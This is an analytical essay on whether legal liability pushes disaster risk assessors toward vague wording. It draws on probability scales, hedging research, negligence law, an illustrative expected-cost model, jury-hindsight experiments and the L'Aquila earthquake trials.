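# Whether fear of legal liability makes risk assessors vague

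## What a vague risk statement is, and how a risk statement can lead to court

Scientists and officials who tell the public how likely a disaster is can be prosecuted or sued if it happens, and many people think this makes them vague. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off northern Japan on 20 April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office and Meteorological Agency put the chance of a megaquake in the next week or so at 1%, compared with 0.1% in normal times (Newsday, 2026). The Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20, 2026* (2026), dated a day later, mentions only "a higher likelihood of a mega-quake in the region than usual". Does fear of the courts lead risk assessors to write "higher than usual" when they could have written "1%"?

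In the Japanese case, there is no sign that fear of legal liability made the committee vague. The Cabinet Office's *Megaquakes along the Japan and Chishima Trenches* (2025), a leaflet for residents, gives both a "relatively higher possibility" than usual and odds of about one in a hundred, based on earthquakes around the world. The committee left out the number even though it was already public.

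A reader can still do more with the 1% figure than with "higher than usual." A town can weigh a week of precautions against a 1% chance. Researchers can also check the figure, at least in principle, over several hundred such advisories. A megaquake should follow only a few of them, and if one followed thirty, the estimate was far too low. "Higher than usual" would be true whether the chance was 0.2% or 50%. A single outcome is weak evidence about either wording. Japan issued an advisory for the same region in December 2025 and no megaquake followed, which counts against neither.

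### Numbers, calibrated words, hedges and vagueness

A numerical probability is a number or range that states how likely a defined event is in a defined place and period. An assessor who is unsure can still give a range, though people often assume otherwise. For example, an estimate of "between 0.5% and 3%" reflects considerable uncertainty but excludes a probability of 20%.

A calibrated verbal scale replaces the number with a word whose numerical meaning the assessors have published. The best-known scale is that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for governments. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set it out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

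| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and "likely" covers a third of the whole range. The guidance also treats the boundaries as fuzzy. "Likely" is still not vague in the sense that matters here, because if only half of a long list of "likely" findings came true, that would show the authors had been wrong. Where there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an explicit range, such as 90–95%, to any of the words. They also tell authors to keep likelihood separate from confidence, which is rated on five levels according to how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. They tell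 authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea.

Calibrated words work only for readers who know the scale behind them. The Japanese committee has its own scale for long-term forecasts, on which a "high" probability is anything above 26% in thirty years, far below the threshold for the IPCC's "likely". Even readers who know the scale may adjust what they take a term to mean according to how bad the outcome would be, as the IPCC guidance acknowledges. Authors have also been criticized for applying the IPCC's framework inconsistently. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes that the panel had not updated the framework since 2010 despite this criticism.

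Hedges are qualifying words, such as "may" or "suggests", added to a claim. Often they make the claim more accurate. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, a study of academic prose, Hyland (2005) found that writers use them for three purposes: to match the wording to the evidence ("X may cause Y", where nobody has shown that it does), to protect their own reputations in case the claim fails, and to leave readers room to disagree. He counted an average of 14.6 hedges per thousand words in 56 research articles from eight disciplines, and the philosophy papers contained almost four times as many per paper as the physics papers. Philosophers are rarely sued over journal articles, so hedging is common even where legal exposure (the chance and size of criminal, civil or disciplinary consequences for a statement) is close to nil. Counting the qualifiers in an official risk statement therefore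 cannot by itself show that its writers feared the courts.

A vague statement fits such a wide range of probabilities that hardly any outcome could count against it. The classic example is from March 1951, when a US national intelligence estimate, the agencies' most authoritative kind of forecast, concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording. Their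 lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and their highest 80 to 20.

Kent tried to fix this with a chart that assigned numbers to five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) through "probable" (75%, give or take about 12) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Enough colleagues laughed at it or attacked it that he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Wark's survey of intelligence language in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other phrases.

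Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", with no adjective, for important matters on which they could give no odds. The Japanese committee has a comparable category, Rank X, for earthquakes whose probability is unknown. Such labels are vague by the definition above, because they exclude almost nothing, but they are honest, because the reader learns that no estimate exists. "Serious possibility", by contrast, concealed several estimates, including Kent's own of 65%.

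### When a hedge is defensive

A hedge is defensive if the assessor would have written something else had there been no legal risk. Suppose a seismologist privately puts the chance of a damaging earthquake this month at 5% but publishes the sentence "an earthquake cannot be excluded". Her sentence is defensive if she would have published "about 5%" with no prosecution or lawsuit to worry about. A colleague whose estimate ranges from near zero to 20% might publish the same sentence without being defensive, because it is the most he can honestly say.

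Outsiders can rarely apply this test, because it requires both the assessor's private estimate, which is usually not disclosed, and the text that the same person would have written under a different law, which does not exist. Kent's story is unusual in including the private estimates, but even those do not show why the text was vague. He had a figure in mind and the published text gave none, yet nothing in his account suggests that anyone feared a lawsuit. He blamed a wish, conscious or not, for an expression that "absolves us completely of the responsibility". A gap between what assessors think and what they publish could therefore reflect either fear of the law or simple reluctance to commit to an estimate.

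Close reading does not help much either. Hyland concluded that it is often impossible to find a single motive behind a hedge, since one "may" can be accurate, self-protective and polite at once. Asking assessors is also unreliable, because an assessor who softened a warning out of fear has a reason to deny it, and a profession that wants immunity has a reason to exaggerate its members' fear. More useful evidence comes from comparing statements made when legal exposure changed but the science stayed roughly the same, such as before and after a trial, or from comparing drafts with the published text.

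Vagueness is also only one of the things that a frightened assessor might resort to. Scolobig (2015), in *The dark side of risk and crisis communication*, asked whether the allocation of responsibility influences what officials communicate, how they describe what is known and unknown, and whom they tell and when. The seismologist with her 5% has at least four defensive responses open to her:

- She can use vaguer wording, and publish "cannot be excluded".
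- She can over-warn, which means stating the risk as higher, or warning more often, than her own estimate supports. She might announce a 20% chance.
- She can say nothing in public, or send the 5% to the ministry on condition that it goes no further.
- She can retreat from advice into purely technical reporting. She publishes the 5% with her data and method, and declines to discuss whether anybody should sleep outdoors.

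These responses show up differently in the evidence. Over-warning produces more false alarms (warnings with no harmful event after them), and an official who over-warns may speak plainly. An official who retreats into technical reporting might even publish more numbers. A rise in false alarms after a trial might therefore be good evidence of defensive behaviour, but it would not support the narrower claim that legal exposure makes assessors vague. Each response can also have a cause other than fear of liability. Many people think that scientists should supply probabilities and leave the decisions to elected officials, and a scientist who does so may simply agree with them.

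### How a statement becomes a court case

In principle, someone who makes a wrong forecast is liable in negligence only if they failed to take proper care. How careless they must have been depends on the kind of case.

A person who has suffered harm can sue for money on the ground of civil negligence. Under the test that the Supreme Court of Canada set in *Mustapha v. Culligan*, reproduced on UBC Wiki, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage both in fact and in law. VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts* explains a duty of care as the basic obligation not to cause another person harm or an unreasonable risk of it, and a professional is judged against what a reasonable professional would have done.

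A risk assessor's liability depends heavily on who is owed the duty of care. A scientist who advises a ministry privately might owe that duty to the ministry alone, whereas one who addresses residents on television has a harder time arguing that she owed them nothing. An estimate of a 1% chance of an earthquake may have been the best available, and so have met the standard of care, even if the earthquake comes the next day. A sloppy estimate gives nobody a claim if no disaster follows, because it has harmed nobody.

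In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and the penalty can be prison. The fault usually has to be worse than in a civil case. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, people act negligently when they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and their failure to perceive it was a gross deviation from the care of a reasonable person. If they consciously disregarded the risk, they were reckless, which is more serious. Open Casebook describes the extra element in criminal negligence as a "plus factor" beyond simple carelessness. Australia's Attorney-General's Department says in its commentary on the federal criminal code that the departure from reasonable behaviour must be gross or shocking, to separate conduct that deserves punishment from conduct that merely justifies damages. These definitions from common-law countries illustrate the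 idea, but Italian judges applied Italian law in the L'Aquila prosecution, the trial of seven experts and officials over reassurances before the 2009 earthquake.

Some people can also be held liable for staying silent. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person can be guilty through an omission only where the law imposes a duty to act, and public officials often have such duties. Scolobig describes the case of Sarno, one of four towns in southern Italy where landslides killed 159 people in 1998. In 2013 the town's mayor was sentenced to five years in prison and banned from public office because he had not ordered an evacuation. The lawyers had argued over whether he had reassured the residents, whether he knew enough to inform them, and whether informing them was his job or that of the prefect, the national government's local representative. An independent geologist who noticed the same rainfall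 and said nothing would probably have had no similar legal duty.

Causation is harder to prove for a statement than for something like a collapsed bridge, because a statement does harm through what people do after hearing it. The claimant or prosecutor therefore has to establish reliance by showing that the victim heard the statement, acted on it, and would otherwise have done something safer. The same problem arises when no warning is given. At Sarno, the critical questions were whether residents had stayed at home because the mayor gave no warning, and how many of them a warning would have saved.

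Sometimes the link between a risk statement and a court case is unusually direct. After the Chilean earthquake of 27 February 2010, Mario Segundo Ovando Garcés heard the regional governor dismiss the risk of a tsunami on local radio and decided not to leave his home in Talcahuano. The tsunami killed him 20 minutes later. In December 2013, Chile's Supreme Court held government agencies responsible and awarded his dependants more than 55,000 US dollars. Prosecutors separately pursued seven public officials, including a former director of the National Emergency Agency, for involuntary manslaughter and lesser offences over the same tsunami.

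The Chilean cases show the difference between institutional and personal liability. The agencies had to pay the compensation and could use public money to do so. The manslaughter charges fell on named individuals, who would have had to serve any prison sentence themselves. People who never spoke to the public can also face personal liability. After the storm Xynthia killed 29 people in the French town of La Faute-sur-Mer in 2010, one of the mayor's science advisers went on trial, as Scolobig reports, for failing to alert the mayor that a dangerous storm was imminent. A scientist whose employer would pay any damages may worry little about a civil claim but a great deal about a prosecution, so findings about how people behave under one threat do not necessarily apply to the other.

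## How legal exposure changes what it pays an assessor to say

An assessor who fears the courts can get into trouble in two ways. The event may happen after she gave no warning, or she may warn people and then nothing may happen. Her expected legal cost for a statement adds the two together, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is:

expected legal cost = p × L × M + (1 − p) × S × F

- p is the probability that she herself gives the event, whatever she says in public.
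- L is the chance that a court would hold her liable if the event happened after her statement. It combines the chance that somebody sues or prosecutes her with the chance that they win.
- M is the penalty for a missed event, such as damages or a prison sentence.
- S is the chance that a court, a ministry or an employer would punish her if she made the statement and nothing happened.
- F is the penalty for a false alarm, such as a reprimand or the loss of her post.

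Her choice of words affects L and S, but not the other three.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a seismologist thinks there is a 1% chance of a damaging earthquake this week. The penalty is 1,000 for a missed event and 10 for a false alarm, in arbitrary units. She is considering four statements.

Suppose the chance of an earthquake this week is 0.01 and the penalty for liability is 1,000. If the assessor tells residents that there is no danger and an earthquake comes, the chance that a court holds her liable is 0.5, so her expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 5. If she publishes "about 1%", the chance of liability is 0.2 and the expected penalty is 2. If she says that an earthquake "cannot be excluded", the chance is 0.05 and the expected penalty is 0.5. She faces no penalty for any of these statements if no earthquake comes. If she raises the alarm, she can't be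 penalized for missing an earthquake, but she has a 0.3 chance of a sanction of 10 if none comes, so her expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.3 × 10, or 2.97.

On these figures, the vague sentence is the cheapest for the assessor, and the honest number costs four times as much. People who believe that legal exposure makes assessors vague presumably assume similar figures. But small changes to the figures make a different statement the cheapest.

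| Statement | Starting figures | Courts treat a documented number as proof of care | False-alarm penalty falls from 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no danger" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "About 1%" | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| "Cannot be excluded" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alarm | 2.97 | 2.97 | 0.297 |

In the middle column, courts accept that an assessor took proper care if she recorded her estimate, data and method. The chance of liability for saying "about 1%" drops from 0.2 to 0.02, making that estimate the safest thing to publish. In the last column, hardly anyone minds a false alarm, so the seismologist does best to raise one even though she thinks there is a 99% chance that nothing will happen.

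The chance of an earthquake (p) and the penalty for missing one (M) don't affect the assessor's choice between "about 1%" and "cannot be excluded", because they multiply both expected losses equally. She picks whichever wording the courts punish less often. A harsher penalty for missed events therefore gives her no additional reason to prefer vague words to numbers, but it does give her a reason to raise the alarm. If M rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and nothing else changes from the starting figures, her expected loss is 5 if she says "cannot be excluded" and 2.97 if she raises the alarm. At the original penalties, she also does better by raising the alarm than by using the vague sentence once she puts the chance of an earthquake above about 5.7%.

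She could also say nothing. If she has no legal duty to speak, silence carries almost no chance of liability and costs less than all four statements. If she does have a duty, a court might treat her silence much like a false reassurance. With a 0.5 chance of liability, silence would cost 5, making it one of her worst options. An Italian court sentenced the mayor of Sarno, who had such a duty, for failing to order an evacuation. Legal exposure could therefore lead independent scientists to keep quiet but have quite different effects on officials who must speak.

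The model leaves out several motives for giving the honest number. Most assessors presumably care about the people they advise, dislike misleading them, and want colleagues to respect their work. The model also treats a 1% chance of a penalty of 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10, but someone facing prison may dread the small chance much more. That dread would make alarms more attractive, for the same reason that a larger M does.

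A purely self-interested assessor might publish a vague sentence, an exact number, an exaggerated warning or nothing, depending on the inputs, so theory alone does not predict vagueness. Whether vagueness benefits the assessor depends mainly on how harshly people judge each kind of statement after a disaster, and researchers have tested parts of this question.

### How people judge a forecast once they know the outcome

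A court should apply the standard of care to what the defendant knew at the time. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* gives two reasons jurors find this hard. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident must have been careless.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much this matters, using 76 Stanford undergraduates and an imaginary lawsuit. The students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge in winter and flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. The American judge Learned Hand proposed this test for negligence,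 under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Kamin and Rachlinski gave the students the 10% threshold, so they only had to judge the probability.

Twenty-five students played a planning committee deciding, before any flood, whether to hire an operator, and six (24%) chose to hire one. The other 51 played jurors and heard almost the same evidence, but after a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge on the recording told them to rely only on what the city could have known when it made its decision, but 29 (57%) still held the city liable. For about half of these jurors, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events might have turned out differently. This made no detectable difference, with 56% of those who heard the warning finding against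 the city, compared with 58% of those who did not.

The experiment was small, and the students decided alone instead of deliberating as a real jury would. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the instruction that the claimant bears the burden of proof, which they acknowledge may have widened the gap between planners and jurors. They do not claim to know which group judged the probability correctly, since people may also underestimate disasters that have not happened yet. But most of the jurors found against the city for doing what three quarters of the planners would have done.

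In the model, hindsight raises L. If it doubles the chance of liability for every statement the seismologist could make before a missed earthquake, reassurance costs 10, "about 1%" costs 4, and "cannot be excluded" costs 1. An alarm still costs 2.97, which was more than the cost of the honest number and is now less. Kamin and Rachlinski similarly predict that potential defendants in accident cases will spend more on precautions than the costs and benefits justify. Hindsight bias is therefore a better argument that legal exposure causes over-warning than that it causes vagueness. Researchers have looked for such over-warning in Italian weather alerts. Hindsight bias would favour vague words only if it made jurors harsher towards "about 1%" than towards "cannot be excluded". The drawbridge experiment did not test that, because the city was on trial for failing to hire someone, not for anything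 it had said.

### Why one earthquake cannot refute a 1% forecast

Jurors might be especially harsh on assessors who give numbers. Events with a 1% chance happen about once in every hundred times, but if an assessor says 1% and the earthquake comes, jurors could easily conclude that she was wrong. If an agency issues a hundred forecasts of 1% for separate weeks and all of them are correct, there is still a 63% chance of at least one earthquake. If one happens, residents will sue over that week, and the court will hear little about the other ninety-nine.

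A long run of judgments can show that a group of assessors is overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) examined 63,130 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian security officials. Statements that the officials thought had a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. A court considering one earthquake has no comparable evidence.

A single event is still some evidence about whether a forecast was right. An earthquake is twenty times as likely if the true chance was 20% as if it was 1%. Suppose a juror thought, before the earthquake, that there was a one-in-a-hundred chance that the right figure was 20%, and that otherwise it was 1%. She should now put the chance that it was 20% at about one in six. That is a substantial change, but it falls well short of showing that the forecast was wrong. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the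 *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for handling such evidence in "a scattershot fashion", though they sometimes recognize that an outcome can be evidence of the quality of the earlier decision.

Judging forecasters only after disasters also rewards the wrong forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed this by simulating a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who adds a large constant to each of the same forecasts. Over 10,000 cases, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among only the cases with roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Lerch and colleagues conclude that if people examine forecasts only after catastrophes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Judging forecasts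 this way corresponds to setting the false-alarm penalty in the model to zero.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) proposes judging forecasts in groups, according to the probability the forecaster stated. An assessor with a good record on her 1% forecasts could present it in court, but a colleague who always wrote "cannot be excluded" would have no such record. This is one way a number might come to count as proof of care, as in the middle column of the table. It helps only where there have been many forecasts, and an assessor of a very rare or unprecedented catastrophe would have no track record to show.

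### Whether words or numbers attract more blame

A forecast that something "could" happen cannot be proved wrong, but that argument might not persuade people who have just lost their homes. Many people who write about forecasting assume that vague words protect the speaker. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, an online post, gives the usual argument that pundits who say something "could" happen can claim credit if it does and, if it does not, reply that they only said it could. It quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's example of a confident forecast that aliens "may" attack the Earth tomorrow, which nobody could ever prove wrong.

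*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) reports three experiments on how people react when an event happens after a forecast that it probably would not. In one, 291 people read about a volcanologist estimating whether lava would travel 3.5 kilometres. Some read that this was "unlikely", some that there was a "20% likelihood", and others read both, in either order. They rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed before and after learning that the lava had gone that far.

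The expert lost credibility in every version, but lost the most with "unlikely" alone and the least with "20% likelihood" alone. Adding the number after the word did not help much, and "unlikely (20% likelihood)" did significantly worse than the number alone. In a further experiment, with 243 people and stories about a flood and a forest fire, "unlikely" again damaged credibility more than "20%" or "10–30%". The last experiment compared a single figure with a narrow and a wide range and found no significant difference.

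"Unlikely" is not a typical vague statement, so these results may not contradict the idea that words are safer. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it draws attention to the event not happening, so if it then happens, readers feel that the expert pointed them in the wrong direction. They expected phrases like "a chance", which draw attention to the event happening, to do about as well as a number. *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2020) then studied the direction in which phrases point. Direction also matters before anyone knows the outcome. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) found, in eight experiments with 4,150 participants, that people thought a result described as "unlikely" had less evidence and less scientific agreement behind it than one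 described as having "a small probability".

In the worked example, then, "unlikely" belongs closer to "there is no danger" than to "cannot be excluded". The experiments support the assumption that reassuring words hurt an assessor more than a low number does. They do not show that a number is safer than "cannot be excluded", which Jenkins and colleagues did not test. That phrase draws attention to the chance that the event will happen, so if their explanation is right, an assessor who used it may fare fairly well after a disaster.

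Publishing a range instead of a single figure does not seem to hurt an assessor. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, gave people mock intelligence reports that contained probabilities. In hindsight, participants tended to blame the source less, and find it more credible, if the forecast had given a range. Jenkins and colleagues expected to find the same advantage but did not. One reason to expect it is the congruence principle, which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* attributes to Budescu and Wallsten. It holds that a forecast should be only as precise as the subject allows, and that an expert who gives an exact figure for something nobody can calculate loses credibility. The two studies disagree about whether a range is better, but neither found it to be worse. For the seismologist, "between 0.5% and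 3%" would probably be at least as safe as "about 1%".

These studies provide only indirect evidence about courts. Jenkins and colleagues asked participants to rate trust and expertise on five-point scales. When they asked what people would do, such as evacuate or pay more for insurance, the answers differed little between forecasts in words and forecasts in numbers. Dieckmann and colleagues asked about blame, but they compared one kind of number with another rather than numbers with words. Trusting a volcanologist slightly less is also different from deciding that the volcanologist should pay damages or go to prison. A better test would give mock jurors the same disaster and the same private estimate, vary only the published sentence, and ask for a verdict.

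### Whether vague wording protects the speaker

Speakers often behave as if imprecise language gives them some protection. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), participants knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had to describe it to someone who did not. Only 14% preferred words to a number when they earned more for helping the other person guess accurately, but that share rose by 25 percentage points when they earned more for pushing the guess up or down. Academic researchers describing research findings to government policymakers showed a similar increase of 29 points.

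Thaler and colleagues attribute this to a wish for plausible deniability. Someone who knows that the chance is 57% may be unwilling to write "66%", which is a lie, but willing to write "probable", which can pass for the truth. A separate group, who could choose between an exact number and a ten-point range, turned to ranges in much the same way, so numbers can also give people deniability if they are imprecise enough.

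The participants had a financial reason to mislead, and their pay depended only on what the other person believed. None of them risked punishment if the truth came out. The experiment therefore shows why a speaker might want deniability, but not that deniability works after a disaster.

A vague statement can also be turned against the person who made it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) recounts that the officer who wrote the report later said he had meant this as a warning, and that the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. Kennedy took it as an endorsement. After the invasion failed, he complained that the chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". If they had written "30%", he would have found it much harder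 to say that nobody had warned him.

Friedman uses experiments and a history of intelligence failures to argue that the usual advice to stay vague may be backwards, because critics can make vague estimates look worse than they were. The CIA's review of *War and Chance* states his historical finding more cautiously, saying that failure to engage seriously with uncertainty has led to blame as often as being specific has. If so, vagueness did not protect intelligence analysts, but numbers might not have either. Analysts also answer to presidents and congressional committees, who, unlike a court, can blame anyone they like.

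Vague wording probably protects a speaker from the charge that her forecast was false, but a court can still fault her for giving people nothing they could use, as the L'Aquila trial court did when it held the experts' generic statements against them. In a court that takes this view, the chance of liability for saying "cannot be excluded" could be well above the 0.05 in the worked example. If it exceeded 0.2, the seismologist would be safer publishing her 1% estimate, even if the court gave her no credit for having documented it.

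## What the L'Aquila courts punished

The three courts in the L'Aquila case disagreed about how to treat hedges and reassurance. None of the statements that prosecutors quoted in the charge contained a numerical probability, so the case cannot show what an Italian court would do to an expert who said "1%" shortly before an earthquake.

### The tremors, the meeting and the interview

Small earthquakes began to shake L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region in central Italy, in December 2008. Crispi's *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018) reports about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a retired technician, spread warnings based on his radon gas measurements that a strong earthquake was close. On 30 March, the day of a magnitude 4.1 shock, the regional civil protection office made the opposite mistake by announcing that it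 expected no more shocks.

Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, then called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, the department's expert advisory body, in L'Aquila for the next day. A press release promised residents all the information scientists had about the tremors. In an intercepted phone call, Bertolaso described the meeting to Daniela Stati, a regional official, as a "media operation" to reassure people, according to the news site Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, Bertolaso assolto dall'accusa di omicidio colposo*.

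Six experts in earthquakes, volcanoes and engineering attended, as did Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a hydraulic engineer. *Scientist Citizens* (Pietrucci and Ceccarelli, 2019) compares the minutes with what De Bernardinis told the public that day.

| Subject | The experts in the meeting | De Bernardinis in public |
|---|---|---|
| A large earthquake | Improbable in the short term, but impossible to exclude | "There is no danger" |
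| The small tremors | Not a reliable sign that a large earthquake was coming | A "favorable situation", because they were releasing energy |
| What would happen next | Nobody can predict earthquakes | "We do not expect an increase in magnitude" |
| What to do | Reinforce buildings | Have a glass of Montepulciano |

De Bernardinis recorded his television interview before the meeting started, so he could not have been reporting its conclusions. A journalist suggested the wine, and De Bernardinis agreed enthusiastically. He gave much the same message at a press conference after the meeting, with one of the experts, Franco Barberi, sitting next to him.

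The idea that small tremors use up the energy for a large one is wrong, as several of the experts testified. They had a chance to say so at the meeting, where, according to a draft of the minutes, Barberi mentioned Bertolaso's belief in this theory and asked his colleagues what they thought. The reply did not address his question directly, and Barberi later told the court that he had been a little ironic. The same draft records that Stati ended the meeting by thanking the experts for an assessment that would let her reassure the population, and that nobody objected. The official minutes left out Barberi's question. The experts signed them on the afternoon of 6 April, after the earthquake.

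Many families in L'Aquila had a habit of going outside after a strong tremor. On the night of 5 April there were two, at 22:48 and 00:39, both of about magnitude 4, but many residents stayed indoors. At 03:32 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake destroyed much of the city and killed 309 people.

Giulio Selvaggi, one of the experts, said he had shown the 31 March meeting a map with L'Aquila in the highest hazard category, but such a map doesn't give the odds of an earthquake in a particular week. The trial judge relied partly on a 1995 paper in which, according to Science Chronicle (2016), a major earthquake at L'Aquila by 2015 was rated certain. Even if that was right, and the risk was spread evenly over the remaining years, the chance in any one week was only about 0.3%. If the tremors had then raised it tenfold, as the April 2026 earthquake did for the Japanese megaquake estimate, it would have been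 about 3%. An honest estimate would have been much more worrying than "no danger", though much less so than Giuliani's warnings.

### The trial court

Prosecutors charged the six experts and De Bernardinis with negligently causing 37 of the deaths and injuring five survivors. The charge, printed in the Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012), accused them of making an assessment that was "approssimativa, generica ed inefficace" (approximate, generic and ineffective) and of giving the authorities and residents "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information. Judge Marco Billi, who decided the case alone, found all seven guilty on 22 October 2012. In his written reasons he strengthened the first phrase to "absolutely approximate, generic and ineffective", as Blitz Quotidiano reports. He sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested.

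Billi accepted that predicting the earthquake was impossible, and he did not convict them for failing to do so. According to Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, Billi took the standard of care from a 1992 law that made "prediction" and "prevention" tasks of civil protection. He read "prediction" as covering the risk of an earthquake even where nobody could foresee the earthquake itself. Italy reworded the clause in May 2012, during the trial, and Scotti thinks the new version would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction.

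Billi expected a risk assessment to cover more than the chance of a shock. His judgment has separate chapters on probabilistic forecasts, the weakness of L'Aquila's buildings and the number of people exposed. His word "generic" was therefore partly a complaint about how little the experts had analysed. An expert who had said only "1%" might not have satisfied him either, though an estimate with its reasoning and a warning about the old buildings would presumably have come closer.

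He also objected to the defendants' excessive certainty. Nobody can predict earthquakes, so nobody could rule one out, yet in his view the defendants had left residents sure that there was nothing to fear. The trial court therefore punished them for both poor analysis and reassurance.

Among other statements, the charge quoted the opinion from the minutes that a large earthquake was improbable in the short term, though impossible to exclude absolutely. In the worked example above, "cannot be excluded" was the safest thing for a frightened seismologist to say. At L'Aquila, a very similar hedge did not save anyone from a six-year sentence. But it was paired with "improbable", which, much like "unlikely", turns readers' attention away from the event. Billi also treated the minutes and the television interview as having the same content, so his ruling does not show how he would have judged the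 hedge alone.

To establish causation, Billi had to find that the defendants' statements kept particular people indoors. An anthropologist called by the prosecution argued that official information, especially from scientists, shapes how communities see a danger and so how they behave. Billi accepted this as a scientific law and added that common experience supported the same conclusion. He then considered each victim in turn, using evidence from relatives and friends about what the victim had done in earlier tremors, whether they knew the outcome of the meeting, and how they behaved afterwards.

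The judge found a causal link for 29 of the 37 dead and none for the other eight, according to the judgment's headings in the Tribunale di L'Aquila index. Scotti describes one case that failed, that of an elderly woman who used to sleep near her door during tremors so that she could leave quickly. Her roof fell too suddenly for this to have saved her.

Critics attacked the reasoning more than the individual findings. Crispi reports the objection that the anthropologist derived the supposed law from the testimony of the victims' relatives and friends, and that the court then used it to interpret the same testimony. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* asks which event was supposed to have caused the deaths: the meeting, the press conference or the interview.

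Billi held the seven jointly responsible for what the public heard and attributed De Bernardinis's interview to the whole Commission. According to Physics World, he thought their guilt was greater because of their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation.

### The appeal

On 10 November 2014, three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists. They convicted De Bernardinis over only some of the victims and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended.

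The appeal judges rejected Billi's standard of care. They held that the 1992 law listed the aims of civil protection without telling scientists how to assess a risk, so nobody could be negligent merely by falling short of it. They said Billi should have asked whether the experts' opinions were correct by the best science of the time. They found no evidence that a different assessment had been possible, and nothing reassuring in what the scientists had said to one another.

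The blog Volcano Madness (2015) reports that the judges did not fault the experts for seeing no reason to think that the earlier tremors had increased the risk. This part of the ruling is open to question. Other scientists accused the judges of failing to understand modern seismology, according to an earlier post on the same blog (2015). A series of tremors can be useless for predicting a large earthquake and still make one several times more likely than usual. The experts' statement that small tremors were not a precursor left that possibility open, but many listeners would take it to mean that nothing had changed. If the experts had given the probability of a large earthquake in a normal week and in that week, the court could have checked both figures against the science.

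The judges separated responsibility for the science from responsibility for informing the public. They regarded the gathering as an informal meeting of experts rather than an official session of the Commission, and assessed each person's conduct individually. In their view, the law made civil protection officials responsible for informing residents, and a participant was answerable for what the public was told only if he had taken on that task himself.

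Two of the defendants had spoken publicly. One, a scientist, had told two television channels that nobody can predict earthquakes. The judges did not find this carelessly reassuring, and no witness mentioned it as a reason for staying at home. His statement was true and legally safe, but it told residents almost nothing about their risk. The other, De Bernardinis, had made confident claims outside his own field before hearing from the experts, and those claims were wrong.

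On causation, the appeal judges rejected the anthropologist's theory because it had never been properly tested. They relied instead on common experience, reasoning that people usually give weight to information from public authorities when science appears to support it. They then looked for evidence that each victim had been in the habit of leaving the house, had direct knowledge of what De Bernardinis had said, and had changed their behaviour afterwards.

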